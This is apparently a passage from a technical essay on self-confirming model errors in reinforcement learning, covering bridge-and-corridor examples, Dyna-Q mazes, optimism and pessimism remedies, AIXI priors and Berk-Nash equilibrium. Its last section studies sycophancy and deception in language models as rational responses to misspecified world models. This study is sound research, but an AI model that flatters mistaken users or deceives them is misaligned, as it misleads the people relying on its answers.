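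Condition 1 also assumes that the agent treats its model as certain. Suppose the robot instead gives the bridge a 1 in 7 chance of yielding 10 and a 6 in 7 chance of yielding 3. The average is still 4, so a trial crossing is expected to yield 2 less than the corridor. But if the bridge does yield 10, the robot gains 4 on every later trip. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later trips have a combined weight of 9, so the trial brings an expected later gain of $\tfrac{1}{7} \times 4 \times 9$, or about 5.1. This exceeds the expected loss of 2, so the robot should try the bridge once. Staying with the corridor would be better only if the discount factor were below $7/9$.

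So the blind spot depends on both the false figure and how the model represents the bridge. If the model predicts only 4, the agent has no reason to check, but a range of possible values can sometimes give it one. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, argue that a decision maker who dislikes unknown odds tends to experiment less and is more likely to end up in a suboptimal "certainty trap". They also identify conditions under which this dislike doesn't change which actions are self-confirming, only the chance of ending up with a bad one.

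### Is the model exact on the path?

No learned model is exact, but the robot can stay trapped despite small errors. It keeps to the corridor as long as its model ranks the corridor first. With the bridge estimated at 4, the corridor's estimate could fall from 6 to almost 4 without changing that ranking. If it fell below 4, the error would lead the robot to cross the bridge, which would free it from the trap. Problems with many steps leave less room for error because small errors add up.

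On-path errors are also easier to correct, because the agent's own data contradict them and further training can reduce them if the model is flexible enough. If it isn't, the model can only fit the data as closely as possible, and Berk-Nash equilibrium requires this best fit instead of an exact match.

A more serious difficulty is the sharp line between on-path and off-path. A pair that the robot meets once in a million steps has positive occupancy, so condition 2 requires the model to be right about it. But a record of 100,000 steps will probably not contain that pair, so a real agent can have no more data about a rare event on the path than about an action it never takes.

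*Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) found this problem in the neural networks that economists use to solve large models of the economy. The usual method trains a network to satisfy the model's equations in the states that its own simulated policy visits. The paper calls the results "self-confirming" because nobody has tested them in other states. In the paper's model of international business cycles with rare disasters, the usual method did not reach a verified solution from any random start, and its errors were about ten times as large in disaster states as on the ordinary path.

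### What old data change

A *replay buffer* stores an agent's past transitions. If the robot crossed the bridge many times under an earlier policy, the buffer contains enough data to estimate the payment well, which removes the blind spot.

A few crossings may not be enough. Suppose the reward for crossing the bridge is 12 on dry days and 4 on icy ones, and one day in four is icy, so the average is 10. If the robot makes a single trial crossing, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it gets 4, records it accurately and never returns. If it must cross on two randomly chosen days before choosing for itself, it gives up the bridge immediately only if both days are icy, a 1 in 16 chance. The error then comes from having too little experience of the bridge in the buffer rather than none, but the current policy still can't correct it.

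Slivkins and colleagues prove that more initial data does not completely remove this problem. In their general setting, an agent that starts with a sizeable sample for every policy can still get stuck on a decoy forever. But their lower bound on the probability of getting stuck falls exponentially as the sample grows, and plentiful old data does make this outcome unlikely in a fixed environment.

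Old data can also go out of date, as in Sutton's maze, where a shortcut opened after the program had learned that a wall was there. A fixed-size buffer also eventually discards its oldest entries. Once the last bridge crossings are gone, further training on corridor trips can change the model's prediction for the bridge, and no remaining data will correct it. Old data therefore remove blind spots when they are plentiful and current, but may only delay the error if the buffer overwrites them.

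### What random actions change

If the robot chooses the bridge at random on 1% of its trips, it will record its first crossing after 100 trips on average. With a fixed payment of 10, one crossing is enough to correct the model. In principle, an agent that never stops taking random actions will eventually correct its errors about every situation it can reach and survive. In a finite run, random actions often only reduce how long an error lasts, and errors that take many unusual moves to discover can outlast any practical experiment.

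If a policy always keeps some randomness, condition 2 covers every reachable pair. But many training schemes reduce the randomness over time, and as they do, the old problem returns.

DreamerV3 and STORM encourage random actions by rewarding the policy for staying unpredictable. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues say this is often not enough when rewards are rare. They added a term to the world model's training that biases its predictions towards outcomes with high reward, and left the rest of DreamerV3 unchanged. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited real experience, the average score rose from about 97% to 153% of the human reference level. This suggests that the agent had been missing a good deal of reward when it relied on ordinary randomness to explore. But some of the improvement came in games with frequent rewards, where the agent may simply have learned faster.

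### What other people's data change

Pretraining gives the model evidence about actions the agent has never taken. If other robots of the same type have crossed the bridge often and shared their records, the blind spot disappears before the first delivery. But the people and machines that supply the data also avoid places they expect to be bad, so blind spots remain where neither they nor the agent has been.

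Outside data can also introduce the error. Suppose the records come from a heavier robot that has to cross slowly and really does earn only 4. A model that doesn't distinguish between the two robots will predict 4 for the lighter one. The lighter robot then stays in the corridor, and its own data will never correct the prediction. The results of Slivkins and colleagues cover an easier case, in which the initial data always come from the same problem that the agent faces, and even then the agent can get stuck on a decoy. Pretraining removes blind spots where the data match the agent's body and surroundings, but where they don't match, it shifts the blind spots elsewhere.

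### What generalisation changes

What a neural network learns about the corridor also affects its prediction for the bridge, and sometimes this removes the trap. If the robot's designers know that the rewards of the two routes always add up to 16, they can build that fact into the model, which can then infer from a corridor reward of 6 that the bridge's reward is 10. Slivkins and colleagues call a problem *self-identifiable* if learning the reward of any inferior choice is enough to show that it is inferior, which is true exactly when no decoy exists.

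They find that the property is rare in the simplest setting, where the agent faces the same choice every time. If rewards are a linear function of an action's features, then in almost all problems the greedy agent can get stuck. The same is true if the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards.

A greedy agent is less likely to get stuck when circumstances vary from one choice to the next. Suppose the bridge looks better for light parcels and the corridor for heavy ones. The robot then crosses the bridge on some days without meaning to experiment, and a linear rule lets it apply what it learns to parcels of every weight. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy agent succeeds under a linear rule if the circumstances are varied enough. If the agent knows only that similar circumstances have similar rewards, what it learns about light parcels applies only to parcels of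 nearly the same weight, and it can again get stuck in almost all problems.

All of this assumes that the model can represent the true rule, and that the designers know which rules it can represent. Neither is guaranteed when a neural network generalises. Generalisation may raise the prediction for the bridge above 6, so that the robot crosses and learns the truth, or it may lower a prediction that was correct and create a new blind spot. Unless the designers know the structure, it is hard to predict where the blind spots will end up.

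Schaab and Scheidegger reduced their off-path errors by training on a wider set of states that included disasters. In a small growth model, this cut the errors in disaster states by about a factor of ten, with almost all of the gain coming from the wider coverage alone. They could do this because they had written down the economy's true transition law, which gave each new state a correct equation to satisfy. A learned simulator cannot provide this check. If the robot imagines ten thousand crossings, its model predicts a payment of 4 each time.

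## Errors that are too optimistic and errors that are too pessimistic

An *optimistic error* is an estimate of an action's or policy's value that is too high, and a *pessimistic error* is one that is too low. A robot that overrates the bridge crosses it and discovers the mistake, but one that underrates the bridge may never go near it, and so may never discover the mistake. The definition of a self-confirming pair is enough to prove that this difference holds in general.

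### The model undervalues every better policy

Let $\pi$ and the model form a self-confirming pair, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. The model is exact on the path of $\pi$, so it values $\pi$ correctly at the starting state. And $\pi$ is optimal in the model, so the model values no policy higher:

$$\hat V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\le\; \hat V^{\pi}(s_0) \;=\; V^{\pi}(s_0)$$

Now suppose $\pi'$ is truly better than $\pi$. Subtracting both ends of the line above from $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$ gives

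$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\ge\; V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) \;>\; 0$$

The left side is the amount by which the model undervalues $\pi'$, and the middle is the reward the agent forgoes by keeping to $\pi$. So the model undervalues every better policy by at least the reward forgone. In the earlier bridge example, always crossing was worth 100, the robot's own policy was worth 60, and the model valued crossing at 40, so the undervaluation was 60 and the reward forgone was 40.

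We can also work out where the undervaluation comes from. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the shortfall in the model's prediction for a single step, which is the reward it leaves out plus the discounted value it leaves out by predicting worse next states:

$$\delta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, \hat V^{\pi'}(s')$$

Adding up the shortfalls along the real path of $\pi'$ gives the total:

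$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - \hat V^{\pi'}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \nu^{\pi'}(s,a)\, \delta(s,a)$$

The model is exact at every pair that $\pi$ visits, so the shortfall there is zero, and all of the undervaluation comes from pairs that $\pi'$ visits and $\pi$ does not. For the bridge, the shortfall is 6 on each crossing, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ gives a total undervaluation of 60.

The result applies to whole policies, so single predictions can still err in either direction. Suppose the bridge has two spans, each with a reward of 5, and the model predicts 7 for the first and −3 for the second. The first prediction is too high, but the predicted total of 4 is still too low, so the robot stays in the corridor. Correcting only the first prediction would lower the predicted total to 2, giving the robot even less reason to cross.

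A model that undervalues no policy avoids this trap, because any policy that forms a self-confirming pair with it is optimal in the real environment.

### Four beliefs about one bridge

Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 6 and the model predicts this correctly. What happens next depends on the bridge's predicted and actual rewards.

| Predicted pay | True pay | What the robot does | What happens to the error |
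|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | Crosses once, then goes back to the corridor | The crossing corrects it, at a cost of 3 |
| 8 | 10 | Crosses every time | The first crossing corrects it, at no cost |
| 5 | 3 | Stays in the corridor | It lasts and costs nothing |
| 4 | 10 | Stays in the corridor | It lasts and costs 4 on every trip |

An error about the bridge lasts if the robot predicts a reward below the corridor's 6, whether that prediction is too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the robot predicts 5 for a bridge whose true reward is 3, it is too optimistic, and the error can last forever. If it predicts 8 and the true reward is 10, it is too pessimistic, but it corrects the error at once. The robot loses reward by staying in the corridor only if the bridge's true reward is above 6, so a lasting error that loses reward must be pessimistic.

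A pessimistic error lasts only while the agent has an alternative that looks better. If the corridor floods and its reward drops to 2, even the robot that expects only 4 from the bridge will cross it and discover that the reward there is 10.

### The two mazes again

Sutton's maze experiments contain one error of each kind. The programs took ten hypothetical steps for each real one, and he averaged the results over 50 runs. When he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps, the programs' models were too optimistic because they still contained the old opening, so the programs headed for it and hit the wall. When he opened a shortcut, the models were too pessimistic because they still contained a wall there. Only Dyna-Q+, which gave a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time, overcame this second error.

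Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the same mazes in their textbook, and CMPUT 397's *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university exercise sheet, reproduces the page. They explain that in the shortcut maze, the more Dyna-Q planned with a model that had no shortcut, the less likely it was to step towards the shortcut.

In the blocking maze, the two Dyna-Q programs needed about 800 steps to find the new route, even though a single collision is enough to correct the model's entry for the old opening. The search probably took so long because the blocking maze also contains a pessimistic error. The models had no opening where the new one was, so the programs had to discover it. They could do so because the old route no longer led to reward, and nothing kept them from wandering. In the shortcut maze, the long route still led to reward, which gave the programs a reason to stay on it.

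Rawat reran the blocking maze in his survey, using a grid of 6 by 9 squares and 30 random seeds. The opening moved from one end of the wall to the other after 1,000 steps, and the programs had 2,000 steps to recover. All the Dyna-Q programs took a random action 10% of the time. With 50 planning steps per real step, Dyna-Q reached the goal an average of 9.8 times after the change (standard error 4.0), and Dyna-Q+ reached it 9.6 times (standard error 2.8). Before the change, the averages were 42.2 for Dyna-Q and 37.4 for Dyna-Q+. Dyna-Q+'s bonus therefore didn't visibly improve recovery. In the textbook's version of the maze, Dyna-Q+ did better than Dyna-Q both before and after the block.

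Planning itself clearly helped. Dyna-Q with only five planning steps gained 4.8 after the change, and plain trial and error gained 0.6.

This is weak evidence against exploration bonuses. With standard errors that large, only a difference of about 10, as large as the gains themselves, would have been statistically significant. The bonus was also small. Rawat set it to $10^{-4}\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the program last tried the action, so an action untried for 1,000 steps earned a bonus of about 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 at the goal. He suggests that seeing the effect would probably take a larger bonus or a longer run. A bonus should also matter less in the blocking maze, where the agent runs into the optimistic error without any encouragement, than in the harder case of a maze where the old route still works.

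### Optimism as a remedy

An agent can avoid the pessimistic trap if its designers make the model too optimistic on purpose. The best-known method is R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. It starts by assuming that every state-action pair leads to the highest possible reward forever. Once the agent has tried a pair a set number of times, the algorithm replaces that assumption with what the agent observed. The optimal policy in this model either takes the agent to unknown pairs, where it learns something, or keeps to known ones. If it keeps to known pairs, no unknown pair is worth a detour even at the highest possible reward, so the policy is close to optimal in reality too.

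Exploration bonuses are a softer version of the same idea. They raise an action's value more when the agent has less information about it. In a maze, the bonus for a distant untried move must affect what the program does at the start, so Sutton let Dyna-Q+ simulate actions it had never taken. Planning could then carry their bonuses back along the route, one square at a time. This allowed the program to plan a long trip to check a distant place, which random actions would almost never reach. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues applied optimism to the world model's predictions, which raised DreamerV3's Atari scores.

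The price is that the agent has to visit many places that turn out to be bad. Suppose the robot's map shows the bridge and 50 other routes, each of which really pays 1, and R-max requires five trials of each. Testing the 50 bad routes takes 250 trips and costs 5 per trip compared with the corridor, or 1,250 in total. The bridge brings in an extra 4 per trip, so the robot needs more than 300 crossings to make up the loss. At a discount factor of 0.9, if the bridge happens to come last, the whole plan is worth about 10 at the outset, against 60 for never leaving the corridor. (This is one reason why even rational agents stop experimenting.)

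In a changing environment, the agent can never stop checking. Sutton suggested using a second learning process to adjust the size of the bonus to how changeable the environment is.

An optimistic agent also needs a way to tell what it doesn't know. A program in a small maze can count its visits to each square, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so a simple count would treat nearly every image as new. A common substitute is to train several models on the same data and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. This fails if the models generalise in the same way. If they all predict 4 for the bridge, there is no disagreement, so the robot gets no bonus for crossing it.

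### Pessimism as a remedy, when no new data will come

Often the agent can't collect data while it trains. A hospital or a factory may have years of records but not want a half-trained program to experiment. Training an agent on a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning, and designers who do this usually want the model to be pessimistic.

Suppose the robot has 100 other routes to choose from. Each has a true reward of 5, and the model's errors are random, up to 3 in either direction. The route that looks best will almost certainly have a predicted reward close to 8, so the robot leaves the corridor, where the reward is 6, for a route where it is 5. Policy training selects the model's largest overestimates in this way even if the model is right on average. A robot that refits its model would try the roughly 33 routes with predictions above 6, get 1 less than in the corridor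 on each, and then return to the corridor. A robot with a fixed dataset gets 1 less on every trip, because it never uses the results to correct the model.

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, address this with a penalty for uncertainty, as Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. In MOPO the policy trains on a reduced reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

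where $u(s,a)$ estimates how uncertain the model is about that pair and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL instead ends an imagined rollout with a low reward as soon as it enters territory the data don't cover. Let $\tilde V$ stand for values in the penalised model. If the penalty is large enough that $\tilde V$ never exceeds the true value, then for the policy $\tilde\pi$ that training selects and any other policy $\pi'$,

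$$V^{\tilde\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; \tilde V^{\tilde\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; \tilde V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

So the agent does at least as well as the model predicts, and that prediction is as high as the data can support for any policy. The agent may still miss a much better policy.

The same penalty does harm if the agent then collects the next dataset. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 12 for the bridge and the penalty is 8, which leaves 4. The robot stays in the corridor and collects more data there. The next model's predictions become more certain for the corridor but not for the bridge, so the penalty stays at 8 and the error about the bridge is never corrected. Without the penalty, the robot would have crossed on the first day and learned the true reward.

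Optimistic and pessimistic methods often use the same quantity with opposite signs. For example, disagreement between models can be a bonus while an agent explores and a penalty when it has to perform. A designer can use both by having one policy gather data and another do the job. I think designers should consider which policy will collect the next batch of data more than how uncertain the model is.

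### Dislike of unknown odds

People can be pessimistic in this way without a designer adding a penalty. Economists call a preference for known odds over unknown ones *ambiguity aversion*. In its most extreme form, a decision maker judges each option by the worst result she thinks possible. If the reward for crossing a bridge could be either 10 or 3, a robot built on this rule would value the bridge at 3, however likely the 10 was. It would value the corridor at its full reward, because that reward is known.

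With only one alternative, the robot behaves just like one that is certain the bridge yields 3. With two alternatives, ambiguity aversion can create traps that no ordinary belief could support. Suppose the robot knows that one of two routes, the bridge or a tunnel, yields 14 and the other yields 0, but not which is which. A robot that goes by averages must give at least one of them an even chance or better of yielding 14, so it values that route at 7 or more and leaves the corridor. The worst-case robot values both at 0 and stays, so it gets 8 less per trip than it could. Battigalli and three co-authors proved a general version of this in 2015, showing that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as players become more averse to ambiguity, because long experience removes a player's uncertainty about the actions she takes but not about those she has never tried.

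### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how bad a pessimistic belief can be for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every possibility and reasons perfectly. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, gives every computable environment a positive starting weight, its *prior*. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its candidates always include the true environment if that environment is computable.

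Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can still make AIXI follow almost any policy. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as always using the corridor, and an ordinary mixture $\xi$ of all the candidates. They then construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The *dogmatic prior* weights $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number.

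1. While the agent follows $\pi$, both $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale values to the same range. A deviation earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.
3. If the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$, it therefore follows $\pi$.

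With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent will keep following a policy $\pi$ worth 0.02 even if deviating would bring it 1. It gives up $\pi$ only if the value it expects from $\pi$ falls close to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a variant of the proof that pairs every candidate environment with a version of it that punishes deviation and has a much higher weight.

Nobody would choose this prior on purpose. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every prior, but it doesn't show that sensible priors behave this badly. Such a guarantee exists for pure prediction, where changing the universal prior adds only a limited number of mistakes, because the data don't depend on what the predictor expects. An agent's prior, however, also affects which data it gets. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not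 of those it doesn't take.

Optimism or extra exploration is a recommended cure for errors that are too pessimistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one candidate at random according to the weights and acts for a while as if it were true. With weights of 1 to 0.01, roughly one draw in a hundred would select a candidate without the special punishment, and the agent might then deviate and discover that nothing terrible happens. But if the punishment is real, deviating ruins the agent permanently.

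### Agents that learn from somebody else's data

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when an agent can't check its own optimistic errors. They trained DreamerV3 on 31 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and simple video games, and compared three agents. The *active* agent collected its own data. The *passive* agent trained on all the data the active agent had stored by the end of its run, without acting in the environment during training. The *tandem* agent saw the same training batches as the active agent in the same order, and differed only in its networks' random starting weights.

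In ordinary supervised learning, changing the random start has little effect on the result. Here the passive and tandem agents did worse than the active one on many tasks, and the tandem agent usually did worst. Only the active agent succeeded in a small maze where a point has to reach the opposite corner. The stored data contained a median of 650 visits to each place along the active agent's final route, compared with 54.5 along the passive agent's and 37 along the tandem agent's.

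Chen and colleagues argue that the gap arises because only the active agent gets to correct its model's mistakes. Every policy trained in imagination drifts towards states where the model predicts too much reward. The active agent then visits those states, and the new data correct the model. The other two agents drift towards different states, because their networks were initialized differently or were trained on the data in a different order, and nobody collects data there. During testing they reach unfamiliar states, choose badly, and end up in even less familiar ones.

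The measurements fit this account, since the model's prediction error on test runs was much larger for the agents trained offline. But prediction error measures only the size of a mistake, so it can't show by itself that the harmful errors were optimistic. A wrong model also explains only part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step, the gap nearly disappeared on one hopping task but stayed large on a task with a four-legged robot. Each result also comes from only three random seeds.

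When the passive agent collected 10% of its data itself, its performance recovered to about the active agent's level. In another version, it collected data only when the model's error on the agent's test runs was at least 1.35 times its error on the stored data. The agent then collected an average of 5.67% of its data itself, ranging from 0.5% on *Space Invaders* to 9.8% on a task of picking up and placing an object. These percentages understate how much the agent must interact with the environment, because calculating the ratio requires regular test runs there.

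The passive agent did even worse when Chen and colleagues kept only the later, more skilful half of the active agent's data, because skilled behaviour covers only a few ways of doing the task. Data from an agent that sought out disagreement between models worked much better on many tasks. But on the hardest tasks, pure exploration produced too little data about the task itself, and combining the task reward with an exploration bonus worked better.

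### When acting does not correct an optimistic error

An active agent normally corrects its optimistic errors because it acts on them and its model learns from the result. This can fail if the agent doesn't survive the trial, which is a particular danger with simulators that never predict a fall. It can also fail if the loss is rare. If the robot gains 10 by crossing a bridge but loses 8,000 on one crossing in 1,000, crossing is worth only about 2 on average, yet the robot has a 60% chance of making 500 crossings without a loss to learn from.

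The agent can also have the right data and fail to benefit from them. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, describe how this happens in programs like Dyna. In planning, the agent adjusts the value of a real state towards the value of the next state its model predicts. An imperfect model sometimes predicts a state that can't occur. The agent never visits that state, so real experience never corrects the state's value, which may still be its initial value. Planning then passes this arbitrary value back to real states.

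Suppose the robot's model keeps predicting that the bridge leads to a depot that doesn't exist, so each imagined crossing appears to be worth 12, while each real one is worth 3. If the program makes ten imagined updates for every real one, the estimate settles near $(10 \times 12 + 3)/11$, or about 11.2. More planning between real crossings would push it closer to 12. The robot crosses every day, records a 3 every day, and still prefers the bridge to the corridor. This is not a self-confirming pair, because the model is wrong on the robot's own path and the error appears in its records.

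Aminmansour and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model backwards. Their program starts from a state the agent has visited, generates states that could have led there, and adjusts the values of those earlier states towards the value of the real one. A simulated state can still get a wrong value, but that value is never used to update a real state. In an environment they designed to bring out the problem, earlier kinds of Dyna failed when the model was imperfect, but theirs did not. They found the same pattern on three standard benchmarks. They acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from passing rewards back over several steps at once, which their method also does.

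## When no available model is true: Berk-Nash equilibrium

A self-confirming pair requires a model that is exact on the policy's path, but some agents have no such model to choose from. Suppose the robot's software can store only rewards between 7 and 12 for a bridge, because its designers never imagined a worse one. The bridge pays 3 and the corridor pays 6. The robot crosses the bridge, receives 3, and lowers its estimate to 7, the lowest value the software allows. That is still more than 6, so the robot crosses again every day after that.

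A set of candidate models is *misspecified* if it does not contain the true model. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for agents with such a set. The agent's policy must still be optimal in its model, but the model only has to fit the agent's own data at least as well as any other candidate.

### Best fit instead of an exact match

Esponda and Pouzo consider a decision that the agent faces again and again. Each time it sees a signal $s$, chooses an action $a$ and observes an outcome $y$. Let $P$ be the true distribution of outcomes and $P_\theta$ the candidate model with parameters $\theta$, taken from a set $\Theta$. The misfit of $\theta$ under the policy $\pi$ is

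$$K(\pi,\theta) = \sum_{s,a} p(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\!\left[\ln \frac{P(y \mid s,a)}{P_\theta(y \mid s,a)}\right]$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the signal. The expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so this is the training loss of a world model again, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. The best-fitting parameters are

$$\Theta^*(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} K(\pi,\theta)$$

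A policy $\pi$ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if the agent can hold a belief $\mu$ about $\theta$ such that

1. $\pi$ is optimal given $\mu$, and
2. $\mu$ gives weight only to parameters in $\Theta^*(\pi)$.

The "Berk" in the name is the statistician R. H. Berk, who in 1966 studied where Bayesian beliefs end up when every candidate model is false. After $t$ rounds, the evidence favours the better of two candidates by a factor of about $e^{t\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their misfit. With a difference of 0.05, the factor is about 22,000 after 200 rounds. More data of the same kind therefore make the agent surer of the best-fitting model, even if that model fits badly.

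Esponda and Pouzo prove that if such learners' behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Their main theorem covers agents who maximise only the current round's payoff, which includes a small random element. The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle.

If one of the candidate models is true, the lowest possible misfit is zero, so the best-fitting models make exact predictions on the path of play and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the best-fitting models also agree on what every action would lead to, including untried ones, a lone agent's policy is optimal.

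### A seller with the wrong demand curve

Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a seller who can charge 2 or 10 for a product that costs nothing to make. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so she should always charge 2. She believes that average sales follow a straight line, $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The line through the true figures has $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, which she considers impossible.

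Suppose she always charges 2. The best-fitting line has $a = 40$ and $b = 3$, and it correctly predicts 34 sales. But it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, the best-fitting lines correctly predict 2 sales at that price, but they predict between 26.8 and 30 sales at a price of 2, for a revenue of at least 53.6, so she lowers the price.

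In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 days out of 36 and 10 on the remaining day, and she believes that $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$.

| Price | True average sales | Sales she expects | True average revenue | Revenue she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 33.3 | 68 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

She expects the same revenue from both prices, so she has no reason to prefer either. Both forecasts are wrong, even though she charges both prices. Her forecast for the high price is more than three times too high, and no number of further sales at 10 will correct it if she keeps to the same mixture. She would need a steeper line to lower that forecast, but since $a$ can't exceed 40, that line would also predict fewer sales at a price of 2, where she has 35 times as many observations.

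The example also shows that the fit on the path can determine predictions off it. A self-confirming seller who always charges 2 could believe anything about a price of 10, but this seller's forecasts for the two prices must lie on the same straight line.

She could not see the problem from her overall accounts. Her average revenue is $(35 \times 68 + 20)/36$, or 66.7, exactly what she expects, because the best-fitting slope makes her sales errors, multiplied by price, average to zero. She would have to split her records by price to see the problem, and she would need a different kind of model to fix it.

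### How a costly optimistic error can last

In a self-confirming pair, a lasting error that costs reward has to be pessimistic. The proof relied on the model valuing the agent's own policy correctly. Without that assumption, the optimality of $\pi$ in the model gives only

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \big(V^{\pi'} - \hat V^{\pi'}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}\big)$$

with all values taken at the starting state. The reward the agent forgoes can come from undervaluing the alternative $\pi'$, from overvaluing its own policy $\pi$, or from both. For the robot that can't store a reward below 7, the alternative is the corridor, which it values correctly at 60 with a discount factor of 0.9. Crossing the bridge is worth 30, but the model values it at 70. The robot forgoes 30, entirely because of optimism about what it already does every day.

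A misspecified model can also be harmless. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a worker misunderstands a progressive tax. Suppose, for illustration, that if she aims for an income of $x$ thousand, she pays about $x^2/200$ in tax, her effort costs her another $x^2/200$, and her actual income varies a little around $x$. Her best choice is 50.

If she thinks the tax is a fixed share of income, she estimates that share from her average tax rate. She ends up aiming for 66.7 and paying a third of it in tax, because she doesn't realise that the tax on her last pound is two thirds. If she instead fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, its slope matches the true tax on an extra pound near her current income, and she chooses 50. The straight line is also false, but it is right about the one quantity her decision depends on. (Some researchers design world models with this in mind.)

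### Sargent's government and its escapes

The classic application is Thomas Sargent's account of inflation policy in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999). In his model, inflation lowers unemployment only if it takes the public by surprise. The government overlooks this and believes that any inflation lowers unemployment. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo present, the truth and the government's model are

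$$U = u^* - \lambda\,(e - x^P) + \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad U = \theta_1 - \theta_2\, e + \varepsilon$$

where $U$ is unemployment, $e$ is inflation, $x^P$ is the inflation the public expects, and $\varepsilon$ is a random shock. The government wants to keep $U^2 + e^2$ low. The public correctly foresees its policy, so unemployment averages $u^*$ at any steady rate of inflation, and the best steady rate is zero.

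If $u^* = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the government settles at an average inflation rate of 2.5. Inflation varies randomly around that rate, and these small surprises move unemployment, so the government correctly estimates a slope of 0.5. It then infers that $\theta_1$ is 6.25, meaning that unemployment would rise to 6.25 if inflation were zero. Leaving out the random variation, it expects a loss of about 39 from zero inflation, compared with 31 now. In fact, once the public came to expect zero inflation, unemployment would be 5 and the loss 25.

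Esponda and Pouzo point out that the government's model is correctly specified when the public's expectation is fixed. If the public expects 2.5 and the government suddenly cuts inflation to zero, unemployment rises to 6.25, as the model predicts. The outcome is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and a government that understood the role of surprise would reach the same outcome if it took expectations as given. The model is wrong about a lasting change of policy, because $\theta_1$ depends on what the public expects and the government treats it as a constant.

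In-Koo Cho, Noah Williams and Sargent found in 2002 that a government which gives more weight to recent data does not stay at high inflation permanently. Occasionally, an unusual run of shocks makes inflation appear to affect unemployment less than it does. The government then sees less benefit in inflation and lowers it. The public adjusts its expectations, so inflation falls while unemployment stays about the same. The government takes this as evidence that inflation has no effect on unemployment and cuts further, and inflation soon approaches zero.

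The government has reached nearly the best policy through another false belief, since surprises still affect unemployment. From new surprises, the government gradually relearns the slope of 0.5, and inflation creeps back up until the next escape. Escapes become much rarer if the government discounts old data more slowly. If it weighted all past data equally, its estimates would eventually move too little to cause an escape.

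### Sycophantic and deceptive language models

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to agree with users who are wrong. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that sycophancy, made-up facts and deception persist because they are rational responses to a misspecified model of the world.

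In their model of sycophancy, an agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct her. The user approves of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of correction with probability $p_H$. The agent uses a single number for both. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$ and correction with probability $1-\theta$. If it agrees a share $\pi_S$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

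$$\theta^* = \pi_S\, p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H)$$

The agent agrees if $\theta^*$ is above one half and corrects the user if it is below. The outcome then depends on whether each approval rate is above or below one half.

| True approval rates | Agent with a single number | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement above ½, correction below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Agreement below ½, correction above | Corrects | Corrects |
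| Both above ½ | Either habit can last | Does whichever has the higher rate |
| Both below ½ | Can switch back and forth | Does whichever has the higher rate |

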